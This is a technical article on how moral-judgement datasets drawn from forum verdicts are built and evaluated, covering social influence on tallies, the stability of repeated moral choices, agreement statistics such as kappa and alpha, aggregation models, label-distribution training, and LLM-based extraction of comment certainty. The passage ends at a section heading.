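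Other differences point the opposite way. The participants had to answer even if they didn't care about the story, while Reddit users who feel unsure can move on. Those who comment may therefore hold firmer views and be harder to sway. Some people could also be more eager to comment when they are outnumbered, which would push the tally back towards an even split.

The choice of stories also matters, because Chen and colleagues deliberately picked more of the divided ones. In 105 of the 135, the smaller side had between 30% and 50% of the verdicts. They also note that participants saw short summaries instead of the comments, rankings and other cues on a real platform, and that the experiment measured only immediate changes. The experiment shows that knowing other people's verdicts can change moral judgements about these stories, but it cannot show how much of a particular forum tally comes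 from influence.

A direct test of whether comments sway verdicts would give one group of readers a story with its comments, give another group the story alone, and compare their verdicts. The workers in the study by Yudkin and colleagues come close to the second group, since they judged the posts themselves. If early commenters sway later ones, forum tallies should be more one-sided than the workers' verdicts on the same posts. But the correlation of 0.59 doesn't measure one-sidedness, and the workers differed from the forum's members in other ways.

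### Text written by machines

Counting verdicts also assumes that each comment gives a person's opinion. That assumption is fairly safe for Scruples, ETHICS, Social Chemistry 101 and the posts that Yudkin and colleagues analysed, which all date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It is less safe for the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which Russo and colleagues drew from the second half of 2024. A machine-written post may still get sincere verdicts from human readers, so the label would record real opinions about an invented case. Machine-written comments would do more damage, since they add votes that reflect no one's opinion.

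Paying people doesn't solve this problem. In their follow-up, Yudkin and colleagues removed 40 of 550 responses because they were too short or because the participant had used ChatGPT. They noticed the ChatGPT use because several people had submitted identical stories about a birthday party. Participants whose ChatGPT stories were more distinctive would have been harder to detect.

### Asking the same person again

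Surveys that collect moral opinions for AI systems usually ask each person a question only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated some of their questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants from Prolific compared 60 pairs of imaginary kidney patients and chose which patient should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognise the pairs.

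The researchers ran two studies and analysed answers from 19 people in the first and 52 in the second, leaving out those who had answered fewer than half of the questions. In the second study, each patient had five features, such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had been waiting. Three of the repeated pairs were easy, and almost everyone chose the same patient. The other three were contested. In one, Patient A would gain 25 years of life and Patient B 20, but B had waited longer and would be able to work more hours. People chose A about 63% of the time.

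Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of times that a person gave their own more common answer. Stability was about 99% on the easy pairs and between 86% and 88% on the contested pairs. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs. In the first study, which used simpler descriptions, stability on the harder pairs was higher, at 90% to 95%.

This measure slightly overstates how consistent people are. It cannot fall below 50%, and even someone who answered each of 20 repetitions by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

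### Why the answers changed

Boerstler and colleagues tested several explanations for why people changed their answers, starting with haste. If rushing were the cause, slower answers should be more consistent, but removing the fast ones made no significant difference. On the contested pairs, people took longer when they went against their usual choice. For one pair, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual ones. Misclicks are also an unlikely cause, because when the second study asked people to confirm every choice, they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

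The number of differences between the patients did not explain much either. One of the easy pairs differed on all five features, just like the contested pairs, and people still gave the same answer 99% of the time.

The best explanation was that some choices were close calls. To test this, the researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for analysing choices between pairs. It assumes that

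ln(*P*(A) / *P*(B)) = Σ *w*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ),

where *P*(A) and *P*(B) are the chances that the person picks each patient, *w*ᵢ is the weight on feature *i*, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two patients' values for it. If the sum is near zero, the person's own priorities barely favour either patient. On the contested pairs, people were steadier when the sum was further from zero, with a correlation of 0.43.

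The researchers also checked whether people seemed to follow the same rule from one session to the next. They trained a separate model on each session's answers, then had each model choose one patient from every possible pair. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average. Some disagreement is inevitable when a model learns from so few answers, so they ran the same test on artificial answers that followed a fixed rule. Those models agreed on 89% of pairs, which suggests that people's choices were less consistent than a fixed rule would produce.

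Models of two different people agreed on 73% of pairs, seven points below the figure for self-agreement. The real gap is probably wider, because these models were trained on all of each person's sessions, and the extra data would have made them less erratic.

### Changed minds and noisy answers

Someone who answers the same question differently the second time may have changed their mind, or may just be inconsistent. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two with a larger version of the kidney study. They planned five sessions, up to three days apart. The patients now had eight features, and six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five.

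On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. As in the earlier study, their answers were less stable when the choice was close. Their answers were also less stable if they considered more features, and somewhat less stable if they took longer to respond.

Keswani and colleagues then measured the stability of each person's decision rule separately from the stability of their answers. They fitted a model to each session and compared the models' choices on 10,000 random pairs, correcting for the agreement that chance would produce. Dividing people at the median on both measures gave four groups:

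| | Steadier rule | Less steady rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Steadier answers** | 147 people | 49 people |
| **Less steady answers** | 55 people | 153 people |

The 55 people with a steady rule and unsteady answers are the clearest examples of noise. They weighed the same features in roughly the same way each session, but their answers varied on difficult pairs. The 153 people who were unsteady on both measures weighted features differently from session to session, which might mean they were changing their minds.

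It might also mean that their answers were so noisy that the fitted rule kept changing. A model can learn a person's rule only from their answers, so the two measures are not independent, and the correlation between them was 0.65. Those 153 people also answered faster than the 55, which suggests they thought less about their answers. The group sizes are weak evidence of how common each pattern is, because splitting people at the median labels half of them unstable however steady they are.

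Both groups with steadier answers came to rely on fewer features over time. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have worked out what mattered most to them, or may have been taking a shortcut because they were tired. A researcher would want to keep the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation applies to a given person, and that researchers also need to collect people's reasons.

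One type of model, trained separately on each person's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. In most tests, its error rate also rose as the weeks passed after training.

### The ceiling on agreement

Instability limits how well anyone can match a person's answers, including that same person. Suppose someone has a usual answer to a question but gives the opposite one with probability *e*, independently each time. Two of their answers match if both are usual or both are unusual, which has a probability of

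(1 − *e*)² + *e*².

If *e* is 0.1, this is 0.81 + 0.01, so the person agrees with themselves 82% of the time.

| Chance of an unusual answer | Person agrees with own earlier answer | Model that always gives the usual answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 99% |
| 6% | 89% | 94% |
| 10% | 82% | 90% |
| 14% | 76% | 86% |
| 20% | 68% | 80% |

The last column gives the highest score a model can expect against a single recorded answer if it cannot predict the person's lapses. This is higher than the person's rate of agreement with themselves because the model adds no lapses of its own. So a model that scores 88% against someone who agrees with themselves 82% of the time has not shown better moral judgement than that person.

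People differ in how consistently they answer, and the figures in the table don't account for this. On the contested pair with the 25-year and 20-year patients, people departed from their usual answer about 14% of the time on average, but some never did and others split their answers almost evenly. Accounting for this variation raises the average self-agreement from 76% to about 80%.

In a tally of many people's judgements, lapses partly cancel out but also make the group look more divided. If 80% of a community would usually clear the poster and everyone lapses 10% of the time, the expected tally is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. Collecting more comments will not bring it back to 80%. The majority verdict stays the same, but a small sample is more likely to miss it.

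It is uncertain how far the kidney figures apply to forum stories, because choosing between two lists of medical facts is quite unlike judging somebody's family quarrel. But Boerstler and colleagues cite similar results for dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, where 8% to 20% of participants changed their answers over time. The control group in the MORALMOMENTS experiment is a more direct comparison, because its members judged the same forum story twice within minutes, without being told what others thought. Of these people, 3.2% changed their verdict. They could easily remember their first answer, so the rate would probably be higher after a week or a month.

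If forum verdicts follow the same pattern as the kidney choices, people change their answers mostly in divided cases. This should have little effect on ETHICS, which kept only forum posts with at least 95% agreement. Scruples kept the divided cases, and many of its labels for them come from a handful of people who might have answered differently on another day.

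## Measuring disagreement and keeping it in the data

In one of the divided cases in Scruples, the poster has kept quiet about a friend who is cheating on his wife. The poster thinks it is none of their business, but has started to feel bad because the wife looks so happy. Eight commenters cleared the poster and seven did not, so the majority label is NTA, the same as in the unanimous door case.

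What a dataset builder should do about the seven depends on why they disagreed with the eight.

### Why people give different answers

The codes alone don't show anyone's reasons, but there are several possibilities:

| Source of disagreement | How it might arise in the cheating story | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A commenter skims the post or types the wrong code | Asking more people, or asking the same person again |
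| Unclear text | "Keeping quiet" could mean staying out of it or lying when the wife asks | Rewriting the story |
| Missing facts | The post doesn't mention whether the couple have an open marriage | Asking the poster |
| Different readings | One reader takes "feel bad" as a troubled conscience, another as mere pity | Discussion, sometimes |
| Different values | Some people put loyalty to a friend above honesty towards his wife | Nothing in the annotation process |

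Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) give a similar list in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, based on 132 papers and interviews with ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They separate unclear instructions from items that lack the necessary information. They also include problems with the annotator's identity, such as a language model answering a survey of human opinion.

More annotation helps with only some of this. If a share *p* of the community would condemn the poster, the share in a random sample of *n* verdicts will typically be off by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For an even split, that is 13 percentage points with 15 verdicts and 1.3 points with 1,500. A larger sample could therefore show that a community that looked evenly split really divides 60–40, in either direction. It would also stop a few slips from deciding the majority label. But extra votes add no information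 about the marriage beyond what is in the post, and they don't resolve the disagreement between people who value loyalty and people who value honesty.

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes random from systematic disagreement. Systematic disagreement has a stable cause, such as an ambiguous instruction or an annotator's settled bias. Hiring more workers averages out random errors, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the instructions lead every worker to make.

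Confusing these causes can be unfair to workers as well as bad for the data. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of annotation managers who treated all low-agreement answers as errors, rejected large numbers of annotators and refused to pay them. Disagreement on that scale more likely means the instructions are unclear or the items unanswerable, in which case new workers would disagree too.

*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, shows how much disagreement can disappear when annotators review their answers. At first, the annotators gave exactly the same answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. They then reviewed their disagreements, corrected errors and marked answers that were different but compatible. After this, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because annotators had interpreted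 a comment differently but accepted each other's reading as valid. This kind of review isn't possible for an old forum thread, because the commenters are no longer available to discuss their answers.

A cheaper check is to ask the same person twice, as the kidney studies did, since people are more likely to repeat an answer they believe than one they gave by mistake. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, reported doing this.

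### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually summarise disagreement in a single number. The simplest is the percentage of stories that two annotators label the same way, but this can be high even if neither reads them. Two people who each answer NTA at random 90% of the time will agree on 82% of stories.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

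κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

Here *P*ₒ is the observed share of matching labels, and *P*ₑ is the share expected to match if both annotators kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement at chance level gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

Suppose two annotators, A and B, each judge 100 stories:

| | B says NTA | B says YTA |
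|---|---|---|
| **A says NTA** | 85 | 5 |
| **A says YTA** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 stories, and each says NTA 90% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

This is fair, even though the two people agree nine times out of ten. At least one of them found the poster at fault in 15 stories, and they agreed about only five of these. If the dataset is supposed to teach a model to recognise bad conduct, that is a poor result, and the 90% figure doesn't show it.

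The same 90% agreement can give very different kappas, depending on how common each verdict is. The table also includes Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa. With two categories, its chance agreement is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of NTA verdicts.

| Both NTA | They disagree | Both YTA | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
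| 85 | 10 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |

(Each annotator accounts for half of the disagreements.) Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* notes that it affects all kappa-like measures. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media commentary to track harms from AI, has an extreme case. Kappa was 0.000 for some sets of items because one annotator had chosen the same answer every time. If A always says NTA, the observed and chance agreement both equal B's share of NTA, so kappa is zero. The researchers also reported AC1 and plain agreement, which were both high.

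But AC1 isn't always better than kappa. In the last row of the table, AC1 is 0.89 for two people who never agreed that a poster was at fault. Whether that deserves a high score depends on whether the dataset's users care mainly about the common verdict or the rare one. The safest course is to publish the table of counts, so that anyone can calculate either statistic.

Many papers grade kappa on Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, where 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, notes that these thresholds are not universally accepted. On this scale, the pairs in the first two rows get different grades for the same rate of agreement. The forum's mix of verdicts has also shifted towards NTA over the years, so a lower kappa on newer posts does not necessarily mean that people disagree more.

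### Agreement among many annotators

Cohen's kappa works for two annotators who label the same items, but a forum thread can have hundreds. Fleiss' kappa handles larger groups by looking at pairs. If *n* people judge story *i* and *n*ᵢⱼ of them choose verdict *j*, the share of pairs who agree is

*P*ᵢ = Σⱼ *n*ᵢⱼ(*n*ᵢⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

For the cheating story this is (8 × 7 + 7 × 6) / (15 × 14), or 47%, and for the door case it is 100%. The average over all stories replaces *P*ₒ. Chance agreement is the sum of each verdict's squared share of the whole dataset.

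Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) point out in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* that this statistic generalises Scott's pi and not, as James says, Cohen's kappa. Scott's pi is an older statistic that averages the annotators' label shares before calculating chance agreement, so it differs from Cohen's kappa when annotators use labels at different rates. If A says NTA 90% of the time and B 50%, chance agreement is 50% under Cohen's method and 58% under Scott's, so Scott's pi will be lower.

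Fleiss' kappa also needs the same number of judgements for every story, which forum data never have. Krippendorff's alpha avoids this problem by working with disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected by chance. It can use any story with at least two judgements. It also allows some disagreements to count as larger than others, which is useful for ratings on a scale. For two annotators and unordered categories, it approaches Scott's pi as the number of items grows, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. In the example with 100 stories, alpha is 0.447 and both Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi are 0.444.

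Zapf and colleagues tested Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha on simulated data. When they deleted half of the ratings at random, kappa was off by more than 20% in all three of their scenarios, because it must discard every item with a missing rating. Alpha was off by less than 1%. Alpha is therefore the natural choice for forum threads, but the test assumed that ratings go missing at random. Reddit users choose which stories to comment on, and alpha cannot correct for that.

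None of these statistics measures validity. If the instructions ask whether an action is "acceptable" and every worker takes this to mean "legal", the workers could agree perfectly and their labels would still be about the law. Most of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed tried to reach high agreement, and several acknowledged that it doesn't guarantee correct labels. They felt they needed high agreement for others to accept their data.

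### Inferring a hidden answer

A majority vote counts everyone equally. Some researchers instead try to work out who is reliable and give those people more weight, using only the pattern of agreement. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, for cases where several clinicians assess the same patients. It assumes that each item has one true answer that nobody observes, and that each annotator has a fixed chance of giving each label for each true answer. A computer then estimates both in a loop:

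1. Take the majority label of each item as a first guess at its true answer.
2. Work out how often each annotator gives each label when the guess is NTA and when it is YTA.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that an item's true answer is *k* is proportional to

*p*(*k*) × Πⱼ *P*ⱼ(*y*ⱼ | *k*),

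where *p*(*k*) is how common answer *k* is overall and *P*ⱼ(*y*ⱼ | *k*) is annotator *j*'s rate of giving the label *y*ⱼ when *k* is true.

This works well if a tumour is either present or absent, but it can give too little weight to a principled minority. Suppose an annotator called Ruth believes that lying is always wrong, even to spare someone's feelings. Most annotators say YTA for 90% of the stories whose inferred answer is YTA and for 10% of those whose inferred answer is NTA. Ruth's rates are 90% and 60%, because so many of the stories involve small lies. A YTA from an ordinary annotator therefore multiplies the odds of YTA by 0.9/0.1, or 9, while one from Ruth multiplies them by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so it would take more than five people like her to balance one ordinary annotator. The stories are not an input to the model, so it cannot distinguish her from someone who clicks YTA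 too often out of boredom.

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), which Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, makes a simpler assumption. For each item, a worker either gives the true answer, with probability θ, or picks a label from their own usual mix, regardless of the item. In the example, an ordinary annotator has a θ of 0.8 and Ruth has a θ of 0.3. MACE would therefore model her as guessing 70% of the time, although she never guessed.

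Lourie and colleagues used MACE to screen the crowd workers for Dilemmas, the part of Scruples that compares pairs of actions. Some screening was necessary, since people paid per answer can click at random. But the screening scored workers by how well they agreed with one another, so it may have removed some with unusual moral views before the dataset could record their disagreement. The screening didn't affect the forum stories, where every extracted verdict counts equally.

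In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) say that these models attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators rather than ambiguous items. The models can overrule a majority if the members of a smaller group agree with each other much more consistently. This is an advantage when the smaller group are experts, but on moral questions it could just as easily favour people who all apply the same rigid rule.

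### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists face a similar problem when they ask members of a community about its beliefs and don't know the right answers themselves. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed cultural consensus theory for this purpose, and applied it to questions such as which diseases women in a Guatemalan city considered contagious. The theory assumes that the community shares one set of answers. Person *i* knows any given answer with probability *D*ᵢ, called their competence, and otherwise guesses. For yes-or-no questions, two people will then agree with probability

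*m*ᵢⱼ = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ) / 2.

Two people agree if both know the answer, and half the time otherwise. Rearranging gives *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ = 2*m*ᵢⱼ − 1, where *D* is a person's competence and *m*ᵢⱼ is the share of questions on which the two agree, so three people are enough to solve for everyone's competence without an answer key. Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 78% of questions, Ann and Cara on 74%, and Ben and Cara on 71%. The products of their competences are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Ann's competence is √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = 0.8, and the same calculation gives 0.7 for Ben and 0.6 for Cara.

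Unlike the models above, the theory comes with a test of its main assumption, that everyone draws on the same set of answers. If this is true, a single competence score per person should explain nearly all the agreement. When a sizeable minority has its own shared answers, a second pattern appears in the data, or some people's competence scores come out negative. The researcher should then conclude that there is no single consensus. However, a few dissenters among hundreds of people won't produce a clear second pattern, and they would be scored as less competent.

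"Competence" here means knowledge of what the community believes, so the term is less insulting than it sounds, and answers based on it support descriptive claims. Ruth may know that most people excuse white lies. If asked what her neighbours think, she could answer correctly without changing her own view.

### Prelec's truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks people both of these things. Each person gives their own opinion and estimates what share of others will give each answer. They then earn a score for their own answer *k* of

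ln(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ),

where *x*ₖ is the actual share who gave that answer and *y*ₖ is the (geometric) average of the predicted shares. They earn a further score for accurate predictions. If 30% of people say YTA and the average prediction was 20%, each of them scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. The 70% who say NTA score ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13.

Prelec's scoring method assumes that people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so those who hold a view expect it to be more common than other people do. Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy under this method if everyone else is honest and the sample is large. The proof assumes that people start from the same background beliefs and update them rationally, but not that the question has a correct answer. People who sincerely hold a minority view are not penalised for it, and can even earn the highest scores.

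A later version does look for a correct answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed choosing whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many Americans wrongly say yes. Those who know better also know that the mistake is common, so "no" is more popular than predicted. In the example above, this rule would select YTA with 30% of the vote. That makes sense if the 30% know something the others don't. They might in a moral dispute, but people may also have underestimated how many others are strict. Forum datasets can't use either version, because commenters don't predict each other's verdicts.

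### One answer per group

Some recent methods produce several answers instead of one. NUTMEG (Xu and Jurgens, 2025) estimates how reliable annotators are within each demographic group and infers an answer for each group. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree with each other, so it doesn't have to assume that people of the same age or gender think alike.

This would help Ruth if enough other annotators shared her views on lying. But each group still gets a single answer, which leaves out the view of anyone who disagrees with the rest of their group.

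### Keeping the whole distribution

The alternative is to store the label distribution, which for the cheating story is 53% NTA and 47% YTA, and to train a model to predict these shares. One difficulty is that a standard model gives a single probability for each verdict. A 50% probability for YTA could mean that half of the community will condemn the poster, or that the community will be nearly unanimous but either verdict is equally likely.

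Lourie and colleagues separated these possibilities by changing the last layer of their model. For each verdict *j*, it produces a positive number αⱼ, and together these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible division of opinion. The expected share of verdict *j* is αⱼ/*A*, where *A* is the sum of the αs. The larger *A* is, the more confident the model is that the true share lies close to this figure. The votes are then like draws from a bag whose exact contents are uncertain, and the chance of a particular tally *Y* of *N* votes is

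*P*(*Y*) = [*N*! Γ(*A*) / Γ(*N* + *A*)] × Πⱼ [Γ(*Y*ⱼ + αⱼ) / (*Y*ⱼ! Γ(αⱼ))].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. (The paper misprints *N*! and *Y*ⱼ! as Γ(*N*) and Γ(*Y*ⱼ), which would make the formula fail whenever a verdict had no votes.) Training adjusts the model to make the recorded tallies as probable as possible.

With only two verdicts, the three predictions below all have an expected share of 50%, but they give very different probabilities to the two real tallies:

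| αs for NTA and YTA | What the model expects | Chance of 7–0 (door) | Chance of 8–7 (cheating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | Near-unanimity, side unknown | 40% | 1.2% |
| 1 and 1 | Any division equally likely | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| 50 and 50 | A roughly even split | 1.0% | 18% |

Lourie and colleagues compared this approach with simpler ones by training RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, in four ways. They scored each model by cross-entropy, the average over the stories of −Σⱼ (*Y*ⱼ/*N*) ln *p*ⱼ, where *p*ⱼ is the predicted share. Lower scores are better. Training on majority labels gave 1.043. The Dirichlet method and plain training on the vote shares both gave 1.027. Treating every vote as a separate training example gave 1.045, perhaps because some threads have thousands more votes than others and so dominated the training.

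Keeping the full distribution helped slightly, closing about 5% of the gap to the best attainable score on these stories, which the researchers estimated at 0.735.

### The best attainable score

That estimate comes from BEST (Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus), a method Lourie and colleagues devised because even a perfect predictor of community opinion would not get a perfect score. They imagine an oracle that knows the exact share of the community behind each verdict but not which members happened to comment.

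The true shares are unknown, so BEST estimates them from the tallies. It first finds the Dirichlet distribution, with parameters α̂, that best fits the whole dataset. For story *i*, the plausible shares given its votes then follow the distribution

*p*ᵢ ~ Dirichlet(α̂ + *Y*ᵢ).

The method draws a set of shares for each story, scores them against the recorded labels as if they were the oracle's predictions, and averages the results over thousands of draws. The estimate is the expected value of ℓ(*p*, *Y*), where ℓ is the researcher's chosen scoring rule.

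A small example with two verdicts and α̂ = (1, 1) shows how this works. It uses the door and cheating stories and a third about a customer who doesn't tip when picking up a takeaway. Three commenters excused the customer and two condemned them. All three stories have the majority label NTA.

| Story | Votes (NTA–YTA) | Plausible shares | Chance that the oracle says NTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 7–0 | Dirichlet(8, 1) | 99.6% |
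| Tipping | 3–2 | Dirichlet(4, 3) | 66% |
| Cheating | 8–7 | Dirichlet(9, 8) | 60% |

The best attainable accuracy on this tiny dataset is the average, 75%. A model that scored 80% would have been lucky or learned something about these particular commenters.

Lourie and colleagues reported macro F1 for the real test sets. For each verdict, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that verdict that are correct with the share of that verdict's cases that the model finds. Macro F1 averages these scores with equal weight, so a rare verdict such as INFO counts as much as NTA.

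| Macro F1 on the test set | Full stories | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 0.161 | 0.342 |
| Humans | 0.490 | 0.804 |
| BEST | 0.707 | 0.846 |

People come close to the ceiling on the pairs but fall far short of it on the full stories. This doesn't mean that they are bad at moral judgement, because a person who gives their own opinion of the cheating story has roughly an even chance of matching the label, even if they understand the story perfectly. The oracle does better because it always picks the side with more support. The paper explains that the comparison for the pairs used five extra workers per pair, but not how the researchers obtained the human score for the stories.

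In simulations, BEST's estimate of macro F1 was within 1% of the oracle's true score for data like the stories, and within about 3% when each item had only three votes. But the simulated votes were independent, whereas commenters in a real thread can read each other's verdicts. Lourie and colleagues note that the reply box appears above the comments, which may limit this influence. If early comments still sway later ones, tallies will differ from the community's independent opinion more often than BEST allows for, and an oracle based on that opinion would score below 0.707.

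The figure is also not a strict upper limit. The oracle always predicts the verdict with the largest share, which maximises accuracy but not macro F1, so a model that predicted the rare verdicts more often could in principle score higher.

### Newer ways to score a distribution

Cross-entropy is an awkward score because a perfect prediction gets 0 if the community is unanimous but 0.69 if it is evenly split. A model can therefore appear to fail on divided stories even when its predictions are exactly right. Cross-entropy also penalizes errors of the same size differently. If 90% of people say NTA, a prediction of 80% scores 0.36, while a prediction of 100% scores infinity.

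Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues dropped cross-entropy for this kind of reason when they organised a competition on learning from disagreement (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025). For unordered labels they used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. Both predictions in the last example would score 0.2 on this measure. For ratings on a scale they used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far along the scale the misplaced votes would have to move.

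The forum's verdicts don't form a scale, but a similar idea could work for them. A scoring rule could count a change from YTA to NTA as twice as large as a change from YTA to ESH, because it alters the judgement of both parties instead of one.

Russo and colleagues use an even simpler measure for the Moral Dilemma Dataset, the absolute difference between the shares of people and of model answers that call the conduct acceptable. They ask the model for as many answers as there are human verdicts, on average 32, so both shares are noisy. If the community is evenly split and the model's probability of calling the conduct acceptable is exactly right, the two samples will still differ by about 0.10 on average, or about 0.06 with a 90–10 split. Part of any gap on divided cases is sampling noise, which researchers should subtract before they attribute the gap to the model.

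### Predicting individual annotators

The LeWiDi competition, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and logical inference but not morality, also asked teams to predict how each annotator would answer. The top three systems all predicted the individual answers first, then added them up to get the distribution. The system in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), which came second overall, for example, gave a language model ten earlier answers from each annotator as a guide.

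The winning team found that using annotators' past answers greatly improved its predictions and that demographic details made almost no difference. Another team's smaller model did benefit from nationality and ethnicity. Individual answers were still hard to predict. On the irony data, the winning team got 28.9% of them wrong, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most frequent answer. Leonardelli and colleagues also point out that every annotator in the test had appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well these systems would work for new annotators.

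Scruples can't support this approach because it stores only the vote tally for each story, not who cast each vote. A new forum dataset could keep an anonymous code for each commenter. This would let researchers see, for instance, whether the same people always side with the poster, but it would also make commenters easier to identify.

Keeping the distribution, or even every individual vote, doesn't show why people disagreed. Xu and Jurgens warn that recorded disagreement may mix real differences of perspective with confusion and fatigue. If two of the seven people who condemned the poster in the cheating story had misread the story, a model that predicts 47% YTA would be reproducing their mistake.

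## Features that language models extract from the discussions

A tally uses only the verdict code in each comment. The rest of the comment may show how sure the writer was, what they cared about and how they reasoned. These details might explain why eight people cleared the poster in the cheating story and seven didn't. Reading tens of thousands of comments by hand takes too long, so researchers increasingly use language models to read them.

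### What researchers extract

The simplest feature is the topic of a post. Nguyen and colleagues found the 47 topics in their collection with a program that groups texts by shared words, and people then helped merge and name the groups. In a 2024 overview of the same research group's work, Xie and Chen add that people tend to see two topics in a dilemma, such as friends and manners. A dataset with one topic per post therefore leaves out part of what readers notice.

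Moral values are harder to extract. Many researchers rely on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds, such as care and loyalty. The older method counts words from a list for each foundation. Xie and Chen report that three widely used lists for the same five foundations had very little in common, so findings about loyalty could depend on the list used. Their group instead trained a language model for the task, which outperformed existing methods.

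Language models also make it practical to extract features that depend on the whole comment, such as the writer's certainty or type of reasoning. Researchers use the same methods on the explanations that models give when they judge forum stories.

### How the MORALMOMENTS team measured certainty

For their experiment, Chen and colleagues needed to know how certain each of the 54,827 comments in MORALMOMENTS sounded. They worked in five steps:

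1. They defined four levels of certainty, from a commenter who cannot decide (1) to one with a highly confident tone (4). In an earlier trial with five levels, annotators agreed less (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58, compared with 0.69 for four levels).
2. Four of the researchers labelled 200 comments from four threads outside the main dataset. The majority label became the reference, with ties broken at random.
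3. They wrote a prompt with the definitions and 14 labelled examples. It told the model to return a reason and a number in a fixed format that a program could read.
4. They compared several models and prompts with the human labels.
5. They ran the best combination on all the comments.

The fourth step made a large difference. These are the alphas between each model and the human labels, averaged over ten random halves of the 200 comments:

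| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| With reasoning before the answer | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| With examples | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| With both | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest and cheapest of the three models, went from almost useless to the best result when only the prompt was changed. A validation figure therefore applies to one model with one prompt, and is weak evidence of whether language models in general can assess certainty. A team that changes either the model or the prompt should repeat the validation.

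Chen and colleagues report an alpha of 0.78 for the winning combination in their main text. This is higher than the 0.69 among the four researchers, but it measures the model's agreement with the researchers' majority label, which is less erratic than any one person's labels. It is fairer to compare the model with each researcher's agreement with the majority, which gave alphas of 0.75 to 0.85. The model falls within this range, even though the researchers had the advantage that their own votes counted towards the majority. It seems to be about as good as one careful human reader, at least on these four threads.

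The researchers then merged the lower three levels into "not certain", and the classifier reached an F1 of 0.92 on the two remaining classes. That is only slightly better than a program that always answered "certain", which would have an F1 of 0.89 if 80% of comments were certain. The AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random certain comment above a random uncertain one, was a more reassuring 0.88. A program that always gave the same answer would get 0.5.

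None of these figures shows whether the definition captures certainty. The prompt lists strongly emotional words as a sign of the highest level of certainty, so an angry comment can count as certain even if its writer has doubts. Merging the levels is also a problem, because someone who gives a single verdict in a mild tone is "somewhat certain" on the four-level scale, but the experiment's participants saw that person counted among the uncertain.

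### Reliability varies by feature

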